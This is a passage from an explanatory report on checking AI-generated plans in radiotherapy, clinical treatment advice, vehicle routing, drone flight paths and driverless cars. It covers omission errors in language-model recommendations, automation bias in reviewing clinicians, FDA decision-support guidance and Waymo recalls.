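Physicist A found every error but flagged 18 of the 20 plans, which is hardly better than flagging them all. Physicists D and E did not comment on margins. A three-dimensional margin is difficult to measure by hand, and a reviewer who recreates it in another program gets a slightly different shape. Neither labelling the targets "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" nor adding a reference outline helped.

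The plans with narrow margins met all the dose targets for the region given to the software, but the clinic's rules required a different region. For that region, the dose covering 98 per cent of the prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

All five physicists came from one institution, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Court and colleagues suggest preventing the error at the start, with default margins and an alert when a user changes them. They are adding both to the software but have not yet tested whether they work.

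### Language models that recommend treatment

A radiotherapy plan can be checked against a prescription, but when a doctor asks a language model how to treat a patient, there may be no written standard for that patient. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists write a standard for each of 100 cases based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields.

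The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the doctor should do it, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant the doctor should not do it, so recommending it was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the most extreme rating.

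Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark whose researchers registered their analysis in advance, points the same way for six language models:

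| Average harm score | From omissions | From wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker than it appears in the table, because its result was not statistically significant in the preregistered version of the test (p = 0.08). Claude Opus also scored the answers and could have favoured its own.

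Both benchmarks measure the harm that could follow if someone treated the answer as complete. Wu and colleagues concede that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned advice to the patient or follow-up visits, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. The rate of harm in a clinic is therefore probably lower, though nobody has measured it. Even a system with no severe errors in 100 cases could have a severe error rate of up to 3 per cent, by the rule of three.

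### Why a checker overlooks what is missing

A plan validator detects a missing action only if a later action or the goal depends on it, as with cool and drain in the reactor. If the plant should also sample each batch to test for contamination, but no precondition or goal mentions the sample, a plan that omits it is still valid.

Many medical actions are like that sample. A plan for a urinary infection might consist of a urine test and a suitable antibiotic. Both are correct, but the plan does not tell the patient which symptoms mean they should return. A checker that tested only the listed actions would approve it. In the NOHARM results, such a checker could have prevented fewer than a fifth of the severe errors, even if it had caught every harmful action.

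To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the plan should contain. For some illnesses, this could be a set of rules such as "anyone who starts this drug has a blood test within two weeks". NOHARM's list required 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, and no hospital could repeat that work for every new patient.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a jury of language models, which would be far easier to scale. But the jurors could overlook the same things as the model they are judging. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that mixing models from different companies helps. These mixed groups did better than a model reviewing its own work or that of a related model. However, some combinations did worse than a single model, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer.

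### Doctors who add to the omissions

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to review the AI's advice. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement with 101 US physicians, each of whom wrote treatment plans for six cases. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two.

Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored lower than those of the leading language models working alone. One reason, according to the chat records, is that physicians often left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 made to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either, even though the score also penalises harmful recommendations.

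*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports a similar result from an earlier trial. A language model helped physicians with complex treatment decisions, but together they did no better than the model alone. In a separate trial on diagnosis, with 50 physicians, help from a language model made no significant difference.

The NOHARM trial shows that reviewers can fail to use good advice. It did not measure how often they would stop bad advice, because nobody deliberately inserted any.

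### Doctors who see wrong advice

The clearest experiments with wrong advice concern diagnosis, not treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

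| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to accept a computer's suggestion against other evidence is called automation bias. Because of it, multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's usual error rate underestimates how many errors get through. Suppose an AI is wrong in ten cases out of 1,000. A very experienced radiologist is normally wrong about 18 per cent of the time, so about two of the ten errors would be expected to get through. At the error rate in the experiment, five or six would. The same calculation can also underestimate how many errors get past a planner's monitor, although a simple monitor fails for reasons other than automation bias.

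The exact figures would not carry over to a clinic, where an AI system would probably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors might make reviewers more trusting or give them less practice at disagreeing, but this experiment cannot show whether they would.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same effect in a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a right diagnosis about tenfold, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also notes that people defer to a computer more when its answer is harder to check. Radiotherapy margins are hard to check, which may be why some of Court's physicists did not check them.

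Experience is the most consistent protection against automation bias so far. It reduced the bias in the mammogram experiment but did not remove it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that further training strongly protected residents when they assessed breast imaging cases, but the study had only 20 residents, who read descriptions instead of images. Explaining the AI's answers does not reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes it makes people trust a wrong answer more.

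All three experiments concern diagnosis. The closest study on treatment is the radiotherapy one, where the errors came from a user's entries rather than from the AI. So there is little direct evidence that a doctor's approval would stop a harmful AI-written treatment plan. Planning theorists have proposed that a person approve every irreversible action by an AI agent, which depends on that person catching harmful plans.

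A sensible precaution would be for doctors to write their own plan before seeing the AI's, then compare the two and decide whether to keep anything that appears in only one. The comparison would show what each plan had left out, and the NOHARM results suggest that the combined plan would be better than either. However, it would take more time and would not catch a mistake that both the doctor and the AI made.

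### Checking guidelines with logic

Clinical guidelines already contain many of the rules a checker would need. In the early 2000s, a European research project called Protocure tried to verify guidelines as engineers verify software. Its researchers rewrote guidelines, including one on jaundice in newborn babies, in Asbru, a formal language for medical plans. They then used a proof assistant to test whether the result had the required properties. Much of the benefit came from the rewriting, which exposed vague terms and missing cases that a human reader would overlook.

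Logic can also detect conflicts when a patient has two illnesses. The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the agency that regulates medical devices, gives a simple example. Patients with asthma should not take a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that can narrow the airways. A solver might therefore receive these rules:

- A patient with high blood pressure gets a drug from list A.
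- List A contains a non-selective beta-blocker and two other drugs.
- A patient with asthma does not get a non-selective beta-blocker.

For a patient with both illnesses, the solver chooses one of the other two drugs. If the patient also has a kidney disease that rules those out, no treatment satisfies every rule, and the solver reports a conflict.

Nobody should resolve such a conflict in the reactor by raising the temperature limit, but in medicine, breaking a rule may be the right decision. A doctor might judge that leaving the blood pressure untreated is more dangerous than risking harm to the patient's lungs, and give a small dose under supervision. A checker that blocked every violation would prevent this, but one that doctors could override would depend on their judgement again.

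Variation between patients is a deeper problem. Twenty conditions that a patient may or may not have produce more than a million combinations, and nobody has written or tested rules for most of them. The same treatment can also affect patients differently. At least two of the patients in Panama had diabetes, which makes radiation injuries more likely and more severe, so the safe dose was not the same for everyone. Patients also want different things from treatment. Even the specialists who reviewed NOHARM's cases changed the recommendations or added missing details in 61 per cent of them.

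A neuro-symbolic design could have a language model draft a treatment plan and a solver check it against such rules, much as Soteria does for airline bookings. This design would be good at stopping known dangerous combinations. But the language model would first have to turn the patient's records into facts, which carries all the risks of translating text into logic. If the language model misses a mention of asthma in an old letter, the solver will approve the beta-blocker.

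NOHARM tested language models on ten versions of each case, made by changing facts that should not affect the treatment. Every model did worse on these versions, but the clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general language models.

### What US rules require

In the United States, a law of 2016 exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how the agency interprets that law, although it is not binding. The software must meet four conditions:

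1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, which data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the user when patient information is missing.

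| Software | Does the FDA treat it as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs, with the studies behind it | no | the doctor has the time and information to review it |
| Radiotherapy plan based on a patient's scans | yes | it analyses images and directs treatment |
| Alarm for sepsis | yes | the doctor has to act quickly |
| Insulin dose calculator for patients | yes | the user is not a health professional |

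Software that offers only one recommendation would normally fail the third condition. But if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

The FDA says that automation bias gets worse when people are in a hurry, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. However, the guidance does not define exactly when a decision is urgent, as the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out.

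The fourth condition requires software to make an independent review possible, but a developer does not usually have to show that doctors catch the software's errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test how people use the product. The mammogram experiment suggests that doctors can miss errors even when they are able to review a suggestion. Even very experienced radiologists, who could see each image for themselves, were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewing the reasons for each recommendation also does little to help doctors notice that a recommendation is missing.

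A developer could produce better evidence by copying the design of the radiotherapy study. The developer would put known errors, including omissions, into a sample of treatment plans and measure how many errors the intended users find and how many correct plans they reject. If the users missed none of 300 planted errors, the rule of three would support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent for errors of that kind.

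The exemption also does not depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs and a list of hay fever tablets can both be exempt on the same terms. That may change for generative AI devices, on which the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Under the paper's approach, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes it, the agency would judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A test based on consequences could require much stronger evidence for the chemotherapy list.

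## Vehicle routing: solver tests, fleet records and recalls

Nobody has written down everything that a good treatment plan should contain, so a program cannot fully check one. A delivery route has far fewer rules, and a program can check them in a moment. The vehicle routing problem is to decide which vehicles visit which places, and in what order, at the lowest cost. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) states it on a graph in which node 0 is the depot and nodes 1 to n are the deliveries:

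minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, subject to x ∈ C

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if a vehicle drives directly from i to j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the distance or time for that drive. C is the set of feasible routes, those that obey every constraint, such as vehicle capacity and customers' delivery times.

Choosing a route is a separate task from steering along it. A routing program uses a map to choose routes once or a few times a day. In a driverless car, other software decides every fraction of a second whether to brake, change lane or go round an obstacle, much as the rover Perseverance steers itself between waypoints.

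### One truck and three stops

Suppose an electric truck leaves its depot at 8:00 with enough charge for 110 km. It has to deliver to stops A, B and C and return. A accepts deliveries until 8:55, and B and C until 9:30. The depot is 20 km from A, 28 km from B and 30 km from C. B is 25 km from both A and C, which are 30 km apart. The truck covers a kilometre a minute, and unloading takes no time.

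| Order of stops | Reaches A at | Total distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8:20 | 100 km | works |
| A, C, B | 8:20 | 103 km | works |
| B, A, C | 8:53 | 113 km | battery runs out |
| B, C, A | 9:23 | 103 km | late at A |
| C, B, A | 9:20 | 100 km | late at A |
| C, A, B | 9:00 | 113 km | late at A, battery runs out |

The second route is 3 per cent longer than the best one, and a dispatcher could use it without hesitation. The third is 13 per cent longer and leaves the truck stranded 3 km from the depot.

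As with other plans, checking a route is much easier than finding the best one. A program checks a route by adding up its time and distance in a single pass. It can find the best route through three stops by checking all six possible orders, but twenty stops have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, too many to check one by one.

### Which routing errors are irreversible

Most routing errors cost only money, such as a tow for a stranded lorry or a refund for a late parcel. Others can do permanent harm. A tall lorry may hit a low bridge, a tanker may catch fire in a tunnel, and a car may lose its grip in flood water. An ambulance may arrive after the patient has died, and a donor heart, which is usable for only a few hours, may arrive too late to transplant.

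A vehicle can usually turn back from a hazardous bridge or tunnel until it passes the last turning before it, so a runtime monitor has to stop the vehicle before that turning. When the hazard is late arrival, the plan can't be corrected after a certain time. If a donor heart has to arrive by 14:00 and the drive takes 90 minutes, it will be late unless the driver leaves by 12:30.

The stranded truck also has a last chance to get home. On the route B, A, C, it has driven 53 km when it leaves A and has 57 km of charge left. The drive home from A is 20 km directly, but 60 km by way of C. A driver who notices the problem at A can skip C and get home. If the truck goes on to C, it has 27 km of charge left for the 30 km drive home.

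### Learned solvers and infeasible routes

Conventional heuristic solvers find a good feasible route in reasonable time but don't guarantee that it is the best one. Neural solvers learn from example problems and can build routes quickly, but *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that they still struggle to guarantee feasible routes and to handle problems of a different size or with unfamiliar combinations of constraints.

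A neural solver typically builds a route one stop at a time, and a filter called a mask removes any stop that would break a constraint. *LMask* (2025) explains why this works for some constraints but not others. If the only limit is the truck's capacity, the mask removes exactly the deliveries that no longer fit, and the solver always has an allowed next step. Time windows are harder because each choice changes the arrival time at every later stop.

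In the truck example, a simple mask would allow B as the first stop, since the truck would arrive at 8:28 with 82 km of charge left. But going to B first is a dead end. If the truck goes to A next, it later runs out of charge, and if it goes to C next, it reaches A late. Looking one stop further ahead would not reveal this, because the truck can reach either A or C from B in time. The mask would have to try every order of the remaining stops. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) points out that computing an exact mask is NP-hard when there are time windows, so the mask can be as hard to compute as the route.

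A dead end in a draft route is harmless before the truck moves, because a checker can reject the route and the solver can try again. If 80 per cent of a solver's routes for a problem were infeasible, and failures were independent across attempts, the chance of getting no feasible route in ten attempts would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The chance would be higher if the attempts shared mistakes. The check loses its value if a dispatcher sends the truck to its first stop while the solver is still working out the rest.

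Repairing a rejected route can be quicker than starting again. Swapping the first two stops of B, A, C gives the best route, A, B, C. Swapping the last two gives B, C, A, which saves battery charge but makes the truck 28 minutes late at A, so the checker has to test the route again after every repair.

The share of infeasible routes in a test depends heavily on how tight the constraints are. With A's deadline at 8:55, four of the six orders are infeasible, so a solver that chose at random would fail 67 per cent of the time. With a deadline of 9:25, the same solver would fail 33 per cent of the time. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling* creates its hard problems by shuffling the stops and then assigning time windows in the shuffled order, so that every problem has a feasible route. This is a fair way to compare solvers, but it cannot test whether a solver recognises when no feasible route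 exists.

According to the survey, researchers use language models to read constraints written in ordinary language, write code that models the problem, invent search heuristics and call other tools. The main risk, as in other translate-and-solve designs, is that the language model misreads a constraint. If it missed A's deadline, the routes A, B, C and C, B, A would tie at 100 km, and the solver might return the one that reaches A 25 minutes late.

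### Checking a drone's path against no-fly zones

A drone's route has to be safe along every leg, not only at the waypoints. Suppose it flies straight from (0, 0) to (10, 0), with coordinates in kilometres, and a no-fly zone of radius 2 km is centred on (5, 1). Both waypoints are about 5 km from the centre, so a check of the waypoints alone would pass the route, even though it comes within 1 km of the centre.

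A constraint solver can check the whole leg. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the drone is at (10t, 0), and the solver looks for a value of t for which

(10t − 5)² + 1 < 4

The solver finds t = 0.5, halfway along the leg, where the drone is only 1 km from the centre. If no such value existed, the solver would have proved that the leg stays outside the zone.

In *Formal Verification for Safe AI-based Flight Planning for UAVs*, Bouchekir, Guzman Cancimance and colleagues (2023) investigated a related approach for a planner that produces flight plans as temporal plan networks, a notation for activities with time limits. They used an SMT solver to verify the planner's low-level requirements and the PVS theorem prover to check the requirements on its design. They aimed to produce measurements that could serve as evidence in an assurance case.

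Proof works well here because a no-fly zone has a precise boundary that someone else has already drawn. But the proof covers only the planned path, and wind can push the drone off it. If the drone can stray by up to 500 metres, the engineer should repeat the check with a radius of 2.5 km. The list of zones must also be current, since authorities can close airspace at short notice.

### How many miles would be enough?

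City streets have no such complete list of hazards, so evidence about driverless cars comes largely from miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

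Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound because it assumes perfect performance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. The calculation also treats every mile as an equally informative test of the same vehicle. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

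Driverless fleets have grown a great deal since then. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the figure in the 2016 calculation. This does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately from serious injuries. The total also combines many versions of the software.

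The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis, but it used crash reports that US law requires and published the data for others to check.

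An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the study, which covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes overall. The overall difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, through 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

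IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. If a fleet is especially good at junctions, for example, junction crashes will make up a smaller share of its total. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

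The safety engineer Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives several reasons to be cautious about calculations based on mileage. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate varies with many factors, so companies can choose a flattering comparison. An average can also hide situations in which the risk is high.

### What recalls show

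In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it can fix the defect with a software update. Five recent Waymo recalls concern what the cars decided to do:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on past stopped school buses | software update |
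| May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed for flood water but did not stop | restrictions on where and when they drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | drove into freeway construction zones | software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | no freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | did not stay stopped for police hand signals | software update |

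The school bus fault came from two features that were harmless separately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars were designed to avoid holding up buses, and that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

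Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation occurred on 22 September. The gradual roll-out had not exposed the fault. Miles driven before August could not have exposed it either, because the older software did not have it. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November. No car hit anyone, so the fault did not appear in the crash statistics.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026 but drove on at reduced speed. According to the report, entering such water can cause loss of control. Slowing down was the wrong response because a floating car cannot brake, though it would have been sensible for a puddle. Waymo compensated for this weakness in its driving software the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from roads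 at risk of flooding.

The freeway recalls show how an error repeats across a fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All seven cars were running the same faulty program, unlike seven human drivers who happened to make the same mistake on one day.

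Waymo updated every affected car by 29 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes how California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the cars' freeway driving on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every city.

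The school bus remedy is also in doubt. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that an update has fixed a fault.

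The average crash rates would have shown little of this. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where two of the five faults occurred. Even on city streets, the average may not show a bad release for a while. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a new release has serious crashes as often as human drivers do, 0.21 per million miles. The fleet would have lost its whole advantage in this measure, but only 0.84 serious crashes would be expected in the first week, so there is a 43 per cent chance of seeing none.

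Shared software also has the advantage that one correction reaches every car, far faster than thousands of human drivers could be retrained. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported an incident to NHTSA on 13 April 2025 and had updated all its cars on public roads by 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*.

Recalls are a poor measure of how often a fleet makes mistakes, because they depend on what a company notices and decides to report. A careful company may file more recalls than a careless one. Recalls also don't show how often human drivers make the same mistakes. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people drive past stopped school buses.

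### Does the average benefit justify rare planning errors?

Supporters of driverless cars argue that a fleet with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes should keep driving, even if it sometimes makes mistakes no person would. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that wider use would also let the cars learn faster. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

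This argument is strong for city streets. Human drivers covering the same distance as Waymo's cars would probably have been in about 840 more injury crashes, and it would be a mistake to ignore those crashes because they are ordinary. The argument supports operating the fleet as a whole, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when the company can fix it or avoid the roads where it occurs.

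The average is also less reassuring when one error can affect every car. By the end of June 2026, the fleet had avoided about 55 serious crashes. If a single faulty release caused a serious crash in one car out of 80, a fleet of 4,488 would have about 56, cancelling the whole benefit. Nothing like that has happened, and a gradual roll-out makes it less likely, but the record of earlier releases cannot rule it out for the next one.

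RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and so end whatever benefit the cars provide. A regulator can reduce that risk by restricting a fleet only where its planning has failed. California's order took Waymo off the freeways but let it keep driving on city streets, where the evidence of benefit is strongest.
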